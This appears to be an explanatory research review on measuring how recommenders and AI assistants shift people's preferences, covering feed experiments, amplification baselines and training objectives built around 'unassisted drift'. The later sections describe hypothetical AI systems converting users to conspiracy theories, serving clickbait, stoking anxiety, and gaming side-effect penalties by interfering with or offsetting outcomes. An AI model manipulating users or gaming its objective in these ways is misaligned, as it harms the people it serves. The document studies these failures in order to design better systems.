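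Accuracy may matter more than any of this in determining whether AI influence is worse than the influence it replaces. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The researchers point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI's effect on how well informed people are depends on what they would otherwise have heard.

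## Whether a world without the AI can be observed

A person who uses a recommender for six months can't also spend the same six months without it. Researchers therefore estimate how preferences would have changed without the system by observing other people, who have something else in its place. If people are assigned to the system at random, the two groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is an estimate of the system's average effect.

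An average across users is enough to judge a product, but it doesn't show what any one user would have wanted without the recommender. A designer needs to know that to train a recommender to keep each person's preferences close to how they would have changed on their own.

Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group gets instead of the system. Studies of social media usually choose one of four options, each of which removes only part of a platform's influence.

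| What the comparison group gets | Influence this removes | Influence this leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow, newest first (a reverse-chronological feed) | Ranking, and strangers' posts that the algorithm picked | Follows that the algorithm once encouraged, and posts that friends found through ranking and passed on |
| No platform at all | Everything the person would have seen there | Other apps, the effects of earlier use, and friends who are still on the platform |
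| Random posts | Tailoring to the person | The platform's general mix of content |
| Another algorithm | Whatever only the first algorithm does | Whatever both algorithms do, plus the second one's own influence |

### Newest posts first

When Twitter began using machine learning to personalise its home feed in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed in reverse order of time. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. The control group had never had a personalised feed, so it shows what happens when people go without one from the start, rather than when they stop using one.

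The researchers measured *amplification*, the extra reach that ranking gives to a set of posts. It is 0% if people with the ranked feed are as likely to see one of the posts as people with the chronological feed, and 100% if they are twice as likely. The posts came from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, and in six of the countries the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing rival. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

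When the researchers instead measured each politician's amplification separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians may share an audience. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people, with no overlap, and ranking doubles both audiences. If each gains the other's audience, the party still reaches the same 200 people, so its amplification is 0%. If they gain 200 new people between them, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 100%.

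These figures measure what people saw and don't show whether their preferences changed. A chronological feed also shapes what people see, because it favours accounts that post often. It reflects whom people chose to follow, but not which posts they would have picked from those accounts. People might prefer the angrier posts but have no way to ask for them, and then an algorithm that shows more anger would be giving them what they would have chosen.

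In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with a further baseline. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from followed accounts. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. The researchers then asked users which posts they wanted to see and built another feed from the ones they valued most. That feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, so the algorithm wasn't simply selecting the posts people would say they wanted. But the feed based on users' answers may also have contained more posts that agreed with their existing views.

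A feed built from people's stated wishes comes closer than a random feed to the ideal of letting users control how their tastes develop. But it is a poor estimate of life without the algorithm, because nobody would have had such a feed then.

### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. On Facebook, the share of content from sources classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Users given the chronological feed used both platforms less, and some spent more time on TikTok and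 YouTube. After three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and participation did not differ detectably from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to think that ranking can influence political attitudes. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. The table shows, in percentage points, how people who switched feeds differed from those who kept the feed they already had.

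| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. A reviewer studying this algorithm over the same summer would therefore conclude that it had moved people to the right if they only switched it on, but that it had no effect on these attitudes if they only switched it off.

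The accounts that people follow help explain the difference. Users new to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off afterwards does not restore the feed that people would have had without it. The same may be true of Facebook. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations can shape whom people follow, and that temporarily changing the order of their feeds doesn't undo this.

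Another possible cause of the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

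Auditors can avoid the problem of people's past use by creating new accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 election, each controlled by an AI agent imitating a person from a fixed description. X's ranked feed showed them more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. The fixed descriptions make the comparison cleaner, but they also prevent the agents' preferences from changing in response to posts, so this kind of audit can measure what a platform shows people but not how it affects them.

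### Leaving the platform

Researchers can also pay people to stop using a platform instead of changing its feed. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day and the rest to do so for one week. The longer break had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinions of opposing parties. But in a 2018 experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. The effect of not using a platform may depend on conditions that vary from year to year, such as what else people read and how heated politics is.

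Even a clear result would be weak evidence of the algorithm's effect, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the adverts. If ranked news made people more hostile to the other party and friends' posts made them less hostile, leaving could have no net effect even though the algorithm had a large one. Six weeks away from Facebook also does not undo the effects of ten years' use.

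### Random posts and rival algorithms

The random posts in Kalra's Indian experiment came from an average user's feed, so the comparison could not detect an influence that all users shared. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit. The researchers programmed automated accounts to like videos about either gaming or food. Gaming eventually made up 67% of what the gaming accounts saw, and food 52% of what the food accounts saw. The researchers compared these shares with what the same accounts saw before TikTok had detected their interest, and with what accounts with the other interest saw. Both baselines came from TikTok's own algorithm. The comparisons show how strongly TikTok tailors videos to a person's interests, but they would not reveal whether it showed everybody a lot of gaming, because the baselines would include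 those videos too.

A rival algorithm can be the most realistic stand-in for having no algorithm, because someone who stopped using one video app would probably open another. The result then depends heavily on which rival the researchers choose. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. On X, according to Gauthier and colleagues, another team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, which influenced affective polarisation. So X's ranking appears to make no difference to partisan hostility compared with a chronological feed, but may well make a difference compared with a feed that demotes hostile posts.

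In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) show the same dependence within one algorithm. X's 2023 system scored a post by adding up its predicted reactions, with a reply worth 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao simulated this system and tried other scoring rules. Changing the point values did little to reduce the spread of posts that linked to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. The spread fell when a post also needed enough predicted replies and quotations to receive a full boost. Whether X's rule gave unreliable posts an advantage therefore depends on which rule it is compared with.

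Researchers testing improvements to a feed usually use the existing algorithm as the baseline. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment, users received either one of five alternative ways of ranking posts or their ordinary feed. This is the right design for finding out whether a change would help, but it can't measure how much the ordinary feed had already influenced people, because everyone in the control group had one.

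### What "amplification" compares

Much of the public argument about feeds concerns whether algorithms amplify certain content, and "amplify" has the same problem as "influence". In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the word presupposes a baseline, and that the obvious candidates give different results. The baseline could be the audience of an average post, the audience the post would have had on its author's own website, or the audience it would have had if the platform had made different choices. Lazar doubts that anyone can make sense of a fourth baseline, the audience the post would have had if the platform had not intervened at all. He notes that other scholars, including Daphne Keller and Luke Thorburn, are also uncomfortable with the term "amplification".

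For example, a bookmaker's post might reach 3,000 people in a ranked feed. If it would have reached 1,000 in a chronological feed, ranking has tripled its audience. If an average post reaches 5,000, the bookmaker could complain that the platform is holding the post back. Hardly anyone would have read it on the bookmaker's own website, so by that standard the platform amplifies almost every post.

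Lazar compares a platform to a noticeboard outside a village shop. The board amplifies every notice on it, compared with having no board. He calls this passive amplification, and distinguishes it from active amplification, in which the platform distributes posts to particular people. He would measure active amplification by how many people's shortlists a post appears on and how high it ranks there, on a scale from 0 (on no shortlist) to 1 (at the top of every shortlist).

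This solves part of the problem, because an auditor with access to a platform's records could calculate the score without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But the score describes only how the platform treats a post. A post at the top of a million feeds may not change anyone's desire to gamble. To find out whether it did, researchers would still need to know what those people would have wanted without seeing it.

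Lazar also warns that talk of "the algorithm" can hide other causes. People amplify one another by following and muting accounts, and it is debatable whether a chief executive who orders engineers to boost a particular user is engaged in *algorithmic* amplification. This matters to a reviewer who wants to separate an AI system from its surroundings, because the system's owner, its users and the people who post on it all help determine what it shows.

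### Control groups that live among users

Randomised experiments normally rely on the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment violates this assumption. People in Twitter's control group saw posts that users of the personalised feed had shared, so personalisation affected them indirectly. The researchers expect this to have made the two groups more alike, in which case their figures understate the true effect.

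The size of the understatement can matter a lot. A recommender might raise its users' wish to gamble by 2 points directly, and those users might then talk about betting so much that everyone around them, including other users, wants to gamble 1 point more.

| | Wish to gamble |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the recommender | 4 |
| Control group, living among users | 5 |
| Users | 7 |

An experiment would compare 7 with 5 and report an effect of 2. The true effect on users is 3, and the control group, which the experiment treats as untouched, has moved by 1.

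Ranking can also change what people write. The published version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli and her colleagues, notes that the 2020 election experiments could not capture this effect. If angry posts reach more readers, people may learn to write angrier posts, and a chronological feed will contain those too.

Indirect effects can make a baseline look worse than it would be if everyone had it. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, squidgetx (2023) recalls an internal report at a social media company that had turned ranking off for a small share of users for a few weeks. These users spent less time on the platform and engaged less with meaningful content, and the report cited this as proof that ranking was good. But their feeds were full of posts by people who were used to ranking. If everyone had a chronological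 feed, people might post less often or follow fewer accounts, and the feed might be more pleasant to read. Similarly, someone who leaves Facebook alone may miss invitations from friends who still organise everything there, whereas friends who all left together would find another way to meet.

Simulation is one way to study a change that applies to everyone. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to the Italian public debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, people spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. This happened in every month they simulated, while engagement fell modestly. An experiment on scattered individuals isn't designed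 to detect such an effect, because the overlap between audiences is a property of the whole network. However, the model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it leaves out any change in what they would write for a different feed.

The other remedy is to compare whole communities. The study of Brazilian soap operas did this, so most of a woman's neighbours could watch the same television as she did. A company could introduce a new assistant in some towns before others. But companies often release AI products across a whole country at once, which leaves no community without the product for comparison. Even with a staggered release, people in different towns would read some of the same websites.

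### AI writing that reaches people who don't use AI

A chatbot can influence people who never use it. They may read a product review, newsletter or campaign leaflet that a chatbot wrote, or take advice that a friend got from one. A study that compared chatbot users with non-users would count this influence as part of life without chatbots.

How serious this is depends on which system a reviewer is judging. If a different company's AI wrote the newsletter, it belongs in the baseline, because unassisted drift excludes only the influence of the system under review. If the assistant under review wrote it, the control group has been exposed to that assistant too, and the comparison will understate its influence if the newsletter shifts readers' preferences in the same direction as the assistant shifts its users'. The problem is largest for a reviewer who wants to know what people would want without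 any AI, since every AI-written text the control group reads contaminates the comparison. In most cases nobody can tell how much AI-written text the group has read, because readers rarely know how a text was written.

Records from before chatbots became common aren't contaminated by their influence, but they describe people who lived with different prices, politics and television programmes. Comparing those records with current ones therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that has changed since.

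### A shift that no developer answers for

When judging one AI system, it is reasonable to leave the others in the baseline. But if every developer does this, a large change can go undetected in all of their reviews. Suppose three rival assistants promote betting, and each has less effect on people who already hear the same thing from another. Each review could then find only a small effect, even if the three assistants together cause a large increase in betting.

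| Assistants promoting bets | Average wish to gamble |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| One | 6.0 |
| Two | 6.8 |
| Three | 7.0 |

With all three assistants in use, the average is 7. Each developer finds that it would be 6.8 without their own product and reports an influence of 0.2. The reported influences add up to 0.6, but together the assistants have raised the average by 3. No developer takes responsibility for the other 2.4 points, and a regulator who reviewed only products with a shift above 0.5 would review none of them. Each developer has a milder form of the excuse that the bookmaker and Assistant B could each make by pointing to the other.

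The error can also be an overcount. If one assistant recommends bets and another arranges the loans to pay for them, the average might rise by 3 points only when people use both. Each developer would then be held responsible for all 3 points, for a total of 6.

A regulator could divide the joint shift of 3 among the assistants. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, each assistant's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the assistants could arrive, one at a time. In the table, the first assistant to arrive adds 2 points, the second adds 0.8 and the third adds 0.2. Each is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each is responsible for 1 point, and the shares add up to 3. To apply the rule, the regulator needs the average wish to gamble under every combination of assistants, including none. If most people already use at least one assistant,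 the figure for none is the hardest to estimate.

### A baseline that moves with each release

The same thing can happen over time to a single product. If a company releases a new version every year, and each raises the average wish to gamble by 0.5, six releases will take the average from 4 to 7. A reviewer who compares each release with the one before will find a shift of only 0.5. Measuring from users' starting preferences doesn't help, because people who begin with the sixth version start at 6.5.

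Measuring from the original 4 would capture the full change but attribute all of it to the company. Perhaps the average would have risen to 5 over those six years anyway because more football clubs took sponsorship from bookmakers. In that case the product caused only 2 of the 3 points. To find out, the company would have needed to keep some people without the product for all six years.

Twitter's control group was an arrangement of this kind, and few companies have published results from anything similar. Even there, the researchers were measuring something that kept changing, because Twitter used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking. X has continued to change the ranking, and in August 2026 it published new weights that cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5, as Li and Gao note. Testing the new weights against the old would measure the effect of that change,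 but not the effect of anything the two versions share.

Measuring the joint effect of several companies' assistants would be harder still, because the same people would have to go without all of them. If three companies each independently withheld their assistant from a random 1% of the population, only one person in a million would be in all three control groups. A regulator could have the companies choose the same people, but people willing to avoid every AI assistant for six years would probably already be unusual, and they would still have friends who used one.

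## What happens when a system is trained to respect unassisted drift

Even a company that could predict exactly how each user's preferences would change without its product would still have to decide what to train the product to do with that prediction. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this question using small invented examples in which the system has complete information about the person, so any failure comes from the training objective rather than a poor estimate.

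### A person whose scores can change

Engineers usually train a system to maximise a *reward function*, a rule that scores each thing the system might do, and assume that the rule stays fixed. In Carroll's model, the person's scores can change, including in response to the system's actions. The model has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind, written θ, covers anything that affects how someone scores an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The model also specifies the situations the world can be in, the actions open to the system, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation and state of mind.

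Under the researchers' definition, a system influences someone if it makes any possible course of θ more or less likely than it would be under the inaction policy. The course θ would take under that policy is the model's counterpart of unassisted drift. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a system that acted at random would still influence people if its actions changed how their states of mind developed.

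Different states of mind may favour different actions. When no policy is best by every reward function, the developers have to choose whose scores count, and the model can't determine that choice.

### Bob's videos and Diana's workouts

In the simplest example, Bob scores a conspiracy video at −100 until one converts him and at +100 afterwards. The full version also includes his scores for being left alone, which are +10 before he is converted and −100 while he is a believer. If the system does nothing for one step, he returns to his original state of mind. The totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob, are as follows.

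| | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the believer | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +30 | −300 | +30 |
| Show a video every time | −300 | +300 | +100 |

A system trained on the scores in the last column converts Bob. Most people would rather use the original Bob's scores, and Carroll and colleagues label that Bob's state of mind "natural".

The same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable, as when a system gets Bob to go running. In the researchers' version, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These scores match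 Bob's table exactly, with tired Diana in place of the original Bob. But many people would now side with the energised Diana, who counts as influenced in the model.

If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, an objective that uses only their numbers can't get both cases right, because the numbers are identical. In the mathematics, "natural" only means the state of mind a person would have if the system did nothing. People who find the label persuasive in Bob's case are relying on what they already think of conspiracy theories.

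Carroll and colleagues take seriously the reply that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left in peace. A more general reply is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the videos are false and whether Diana signed up for the trainer. The researchers accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could record everything morally important about every situation. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. The model therefore can't directly record that Diana wants to become someone who enjoys exercise, which would be the best reason for nudging her.

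Another objection is that Bob's scores are too mild. If conversion is so bad, the original Bob should score it low enough that no number of enjoyable videos could make up for it. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up scores from different states of mind also assumes that the scores are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

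### Scoring actions by the preferences a person would have had

One way to build unassisted drift into training is to score everything the system does by the preferences the person would have had without it. The system then maximises

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here π₀ is the inaction policy, and P is the probability that the person would have been in state of mind θ at step t under that policy. R_θ is the score that someone in that state of mind gives to action aₜ, which takes the world from situation sₜ to sₜ₊₁. E is again an average and Σ a sum.

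Suppose a man had a 70% chance of becoming keen on gambling without the assistant and a 30% chance of losing interest. If the keen version of him would score a betting tip at +10 and the other version would score it at −20, the tip's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or +1. The calculation ignores what he actually thinks of the tip. The researchers consider this objective similar to those of the two 2022 papers that introduced the idea of natural preferences.

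Training a system to respect unassisted drift works for Bob, who would have kept his dislike of conspiracy theories anyway, so the system leaves him alone. But it fails for Derek, an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps this ambition but never acts on it. His assistant could motivate him to write, but if he became a poet, he would find that he hated it.

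Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the objective rewards the assistant for every step he spends as one, even though Derek scores each of those steps at −10. Training the assistant to satisfy his unassisted preferences has led it to change what he wants, because he stops wanting to be a poet once he becomes one. Someone who values achievement above happiness might defend the assistant's first push, but it is harder to defend continuing to push him after he wants to stop.

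Farquhar and colleagues would say that this assistant has no incentive to control Derek's preferences, since it would score just as well if writing poetry left them unchanged. Carroll and colleagues say it does have an incentive to influence him, because every policy that scores highest on the objective changes what he wants. The disagreement is partly about the word "incentive". Farquhar's method doesn't prevent side effects on preferences, and Derek's case shows that these can be as large as any change a manipulator would aim for.

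The same thing can happen in another of Carroll's examples, where clickbait pleases readers at first and then makes them distrust a news site's recommendations. The researchers treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the site and would enjoy some clickbait. The system scores its choices by that reader's preferences, so the score leaves out the harm clickbait does to the real reader, and the system serves clickbait at every step, even after the real reader has become disillusioned. If the developers had used the reader's actual preferences and let the system plan far enough ahead, it would have accounted for the loss of trust and mostly served news.

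In these examples, Bob, Diana, Derek and the reader would all stay as they are if the system did nothing, so scoring by their starting preferences would give the same results. The results differ for the gambler, whose wish to bet starts at 4 out of 10 and would rise to 7 because of adverts. Suppose he scores a betting tip at his wish minus 5, which is −1 at 4 and +2 at 7. His assistant has taught him to budget, and as a side effect his wish has stayed at 4. The objective still values each tip at +2, because his wish would have risen to 7 without the assistant, so the assistant sends him tips he doesn't want. If the objective used his starting preferences, each tip would count as −1 and the assistant would send none.

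### Forbidding any departure

Developers could instead let the system serve people's actual preferences but forbid it to alter their course. The system maximises

E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

The expression on the left adds up the person's scores at each step, with each score based on their state of mind at the time. The condition on the right requires every possible course of θ to be exactly as likely under the system's policy π as under inaction.

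This protects Derek from the poetry and the reader from the clickbait. The table gives the best policy in each example.

| Training objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences, no restriction | Shows him conspiracies | Nudges her | Leaves him alone | Mostly serves news |
| Unassisted preferences | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait |
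| Actual preferences, no departure from drift | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone | Serves news |

Every entry in the last row is whatever the researchers defined as doing nothing. This result is common because most useful actions change people a little; a good lentil recipe, for example, may give someone a taste for lentils. The system can act only if its actions don't affect the person's state of mind or if their effects cancel out. If a lesson about bookmakers' odds would lower the gambler's wish to bet, his assistant would have to withhold it or offset it by making him keener to bet, so that he still reached 7 on schedule.

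Under both objectives, a system also loses the chance to help people do better than they would have alone, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Suppose the gambler asks for help to stop. If the assistant scores its actions by his unassisted preferences, it gets no credit for satisfying the preferences he has after stopping, because it values everything as he would have at 7. If it may not alter his drift at all, it has to refuse. Teaching programs and therapy chatbots would be largely pointless under such a rule, since people use them to change.

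### Changes that every version of a person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that allows some influence without requiring anyone to say which preferences are good. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the average total score of policy π as judged by someone in state of mind θ. Several policies may pass, so the researchers add that the system must not choose one if another passing policy scores at least as high under every reward function and higher under at least one.

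The paper's example of the rule is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future Taylors agree with the undecided one that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, so in effect the assistant may pick Taylor's profession arbitrarily.

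The rule also prevents a system from overruling a person whose possible selves all agree. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and an action at 0, but the action would make them more enthusiastic, and they would then score inaction at 25 and the action at 20. They prefer inaction in both states, but a system that adds up the scores they give at the time will keep acting until the last step, because 20 is more than 5. The new rule forbids this. It is similar to the idea in game theory that nobody should be worse off for taking part in a deal.

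The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested a simpler test for *nudges*, small changes in how someone presents a choice. People should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had asked only whether people judged themselves better off afterwards, and a nudge that manipulated their preferences could pass that test. Carroll's rule extends Pettigrew's test from one nudge to a series of actions, and it also takes into account states of mind that the person never enters.

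Consulting so many versions of a person makes the rule very strict. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy videos, which is welcome, but tired Diana vetoes the nudges for the same numerical reason. The gambler who asks for help to stop may not get it, because the version of him at 7 would rather keep the tips. A version counts if any policy open to the system could produce it, so a more capable system, which could produce more versions, may face more vetoes even if it never uses that ability.

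The rule can also allow influence that many people would object to. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie thinks drinking two units is better than drinking one, so the policy passes. But Charlie first scored his situation at −1, and he now scores it at −5 because he is more worried and still missing his target. The rule compares policies by each version's own standard and does not take into account whether the change has made Charlie less satisfied. Carroll and colleagues call the example implausible and mark this policy as hard to assess.

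Unassisted drift still has a special role here, because every version of the person compares the alternatives with inaction. If adverts would lead the gambler to lose his house, an assistant only has to do better than that in the judgment of all his possible selves. Inaction always passes, since no policy can be worse than itself. The gambler's preferences change a good deal when nobody intervenes, so Kanwal and Tran are wrong to say that inaction passes because it leaves preferences unchanged. The rule does let the assistant help Taylor, so their conclusion that it becomes trivial is too strong as a general claim, but it is right about Bob, Diana and Derek.

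### A plate of sushi and a vase

Researchers who study *side effects*, the unnecessary changes that a system causes while doing its job, met many of these difficulties before anyone applied such baselines to preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the system's reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

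Here r is the reward for doing the job, d measures how far the world is from a baseline state s′, and β sets how much that distance matters. The researchers tested several baselines with simple simulated agents on small grids.

In one test, an agent has to cross a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the restaurant's starting state, the agent can be penalized when the customer eats the sushi, even though the agent didn't cause it. Two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

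An AI tutor could interfere with a pupil's preferences in the same way. Suppose a girl's wish to study maths is 4 out of 10 when the tutor starts preparing her for an exam, and each week the company penalises the tutor one point for every point her wish differs from 4. An inspiring teacher at school is about to raise her wish to 8. The tutor can avoid a weekly penalty of 4 points by making maths seem dull whenever the teacher has made it exciting.

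In the other test, a vase sits on a moving belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase is broken in that baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break. The researchers call this *offsetting*.

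Suppose that, without the tutor, the girl would have become discouraged and her wish to study maths would have fallen to 2. The tutor gets her through the exam, earns its reward and leaves her wish at 6. If the company penalises distance from unassisted drift, the tutor now loses 4 points every week for an improvement it brought about. It does best by discouraging her until her wish falls to 2. Carroll's 2022 penalty for shifting preferences could create a similar incentive, because at every step it compares preferences under the recommender with a path that begins before the recommender has acted.

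On a scale from 0 for undesired behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour, agents without any penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The penalties that caused interference or offsetting brought these scores down to 0, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than none. Offsetting also depended on what was penalised. Some versions penalised the agent only for making things impossible to reach later. Taking a vase off a belt doesn't do that, so the agent had nothing to offset. A company could similarly penalise its tutor only for changes that the girl couldn't reverse, but it would have to find out which changes those are.

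### Starting the comparison afresh at every step

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues used a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The tutor is penalized once, when it raises the girl's interest, and gains nothing by lowering it later. Some effects are delayed, such as when an agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later. To account for these, they also simulated what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing. In their tests, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

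But this comparison depends heavily on what would happen if the system stopped now. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A chatbot that a lonely man talks to every night could be in a similar position. If he would break down without tonight's conversation, the chatbot can do him a good deal of harm and still compare well with saying nothing, even if it made him dependent.

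Recalculating the baseline at every step can also make a past change permanent. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that scores its actions by unassisted preferences but recalculates these at each step from the person's current state of mind. Suppose Bob is already a believer. He would return to his original views after one step of inaction, but the system scores that step by his preferences as a believer, which give +100 to a video and −100 to none. The system shows him a video, which keeps him a believer, and the next calculation gives the same result. A baseline fixed before the system's first action would have favoured letting him recover, but that kind of baseline can also reward a tutor for undoing its own good work.

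### Changes to the method since 2025

Some later work keeps the stepwise baseline and changes the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes that its value estimates class as negative. A tutor trained this way would incur no penalty for raising a girl's interest in maths if the estimates classed the increase as good. Somebody therefore has to judge which preference changes are good, and designers hoped to avoid that judgment by using unassisted drift.

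*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during operation, and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. This could help a developer who has set β so high that the system does nothing useful. It wouldn't distinguish Bob from Diana, because a penalty based only on their scores would be the same for both at any weight.

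*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline used to measure and limit a system's impact from a value used to judge its performance. Work on side effects uses inaction as a baseline, whereas Carroll's rule of unambiguous desirability uses it to judge performance. The paper also describes the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare the system instead with one that always hands the decision to a human. For Diana, this could be a trainer that asks every evening whether she wants a nudge. Asking respects her more than silence does, but she would be tired when she answered.

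Kanwal and Tran go furthest in adding information that is missing from the numbers. Besides capping influence, they would require that a system not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and that the person not reject the result in hindsight. Conspiracy videos would presumably fail the error requirement and an honest nudge to exercise would pass it, so it separates Bob from Diana. It doesn't protect Derek, whom nobody has misled, but the hindsight requirement does, because he would look back and reject his life as a poet. The hindsight requirement would miss Bob, who would approve of his life once converted.

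Their formula for factual error requires that the expected error not rise from one step to the next, whatever the cause. If a newspaper is about to mislead someone, that person's assistant breaches the requirement unless it prevents or corrects the mistake. The same incentive made Krakovna's agent take the sushi off the belt, but many people would welcome it here. Whether an assistant should block a change that others are causing depends on what the change is. Keswani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that researchers still lack methods for understanding how different people's preferences change and for keeping AI systems aligned with those changing preferences.
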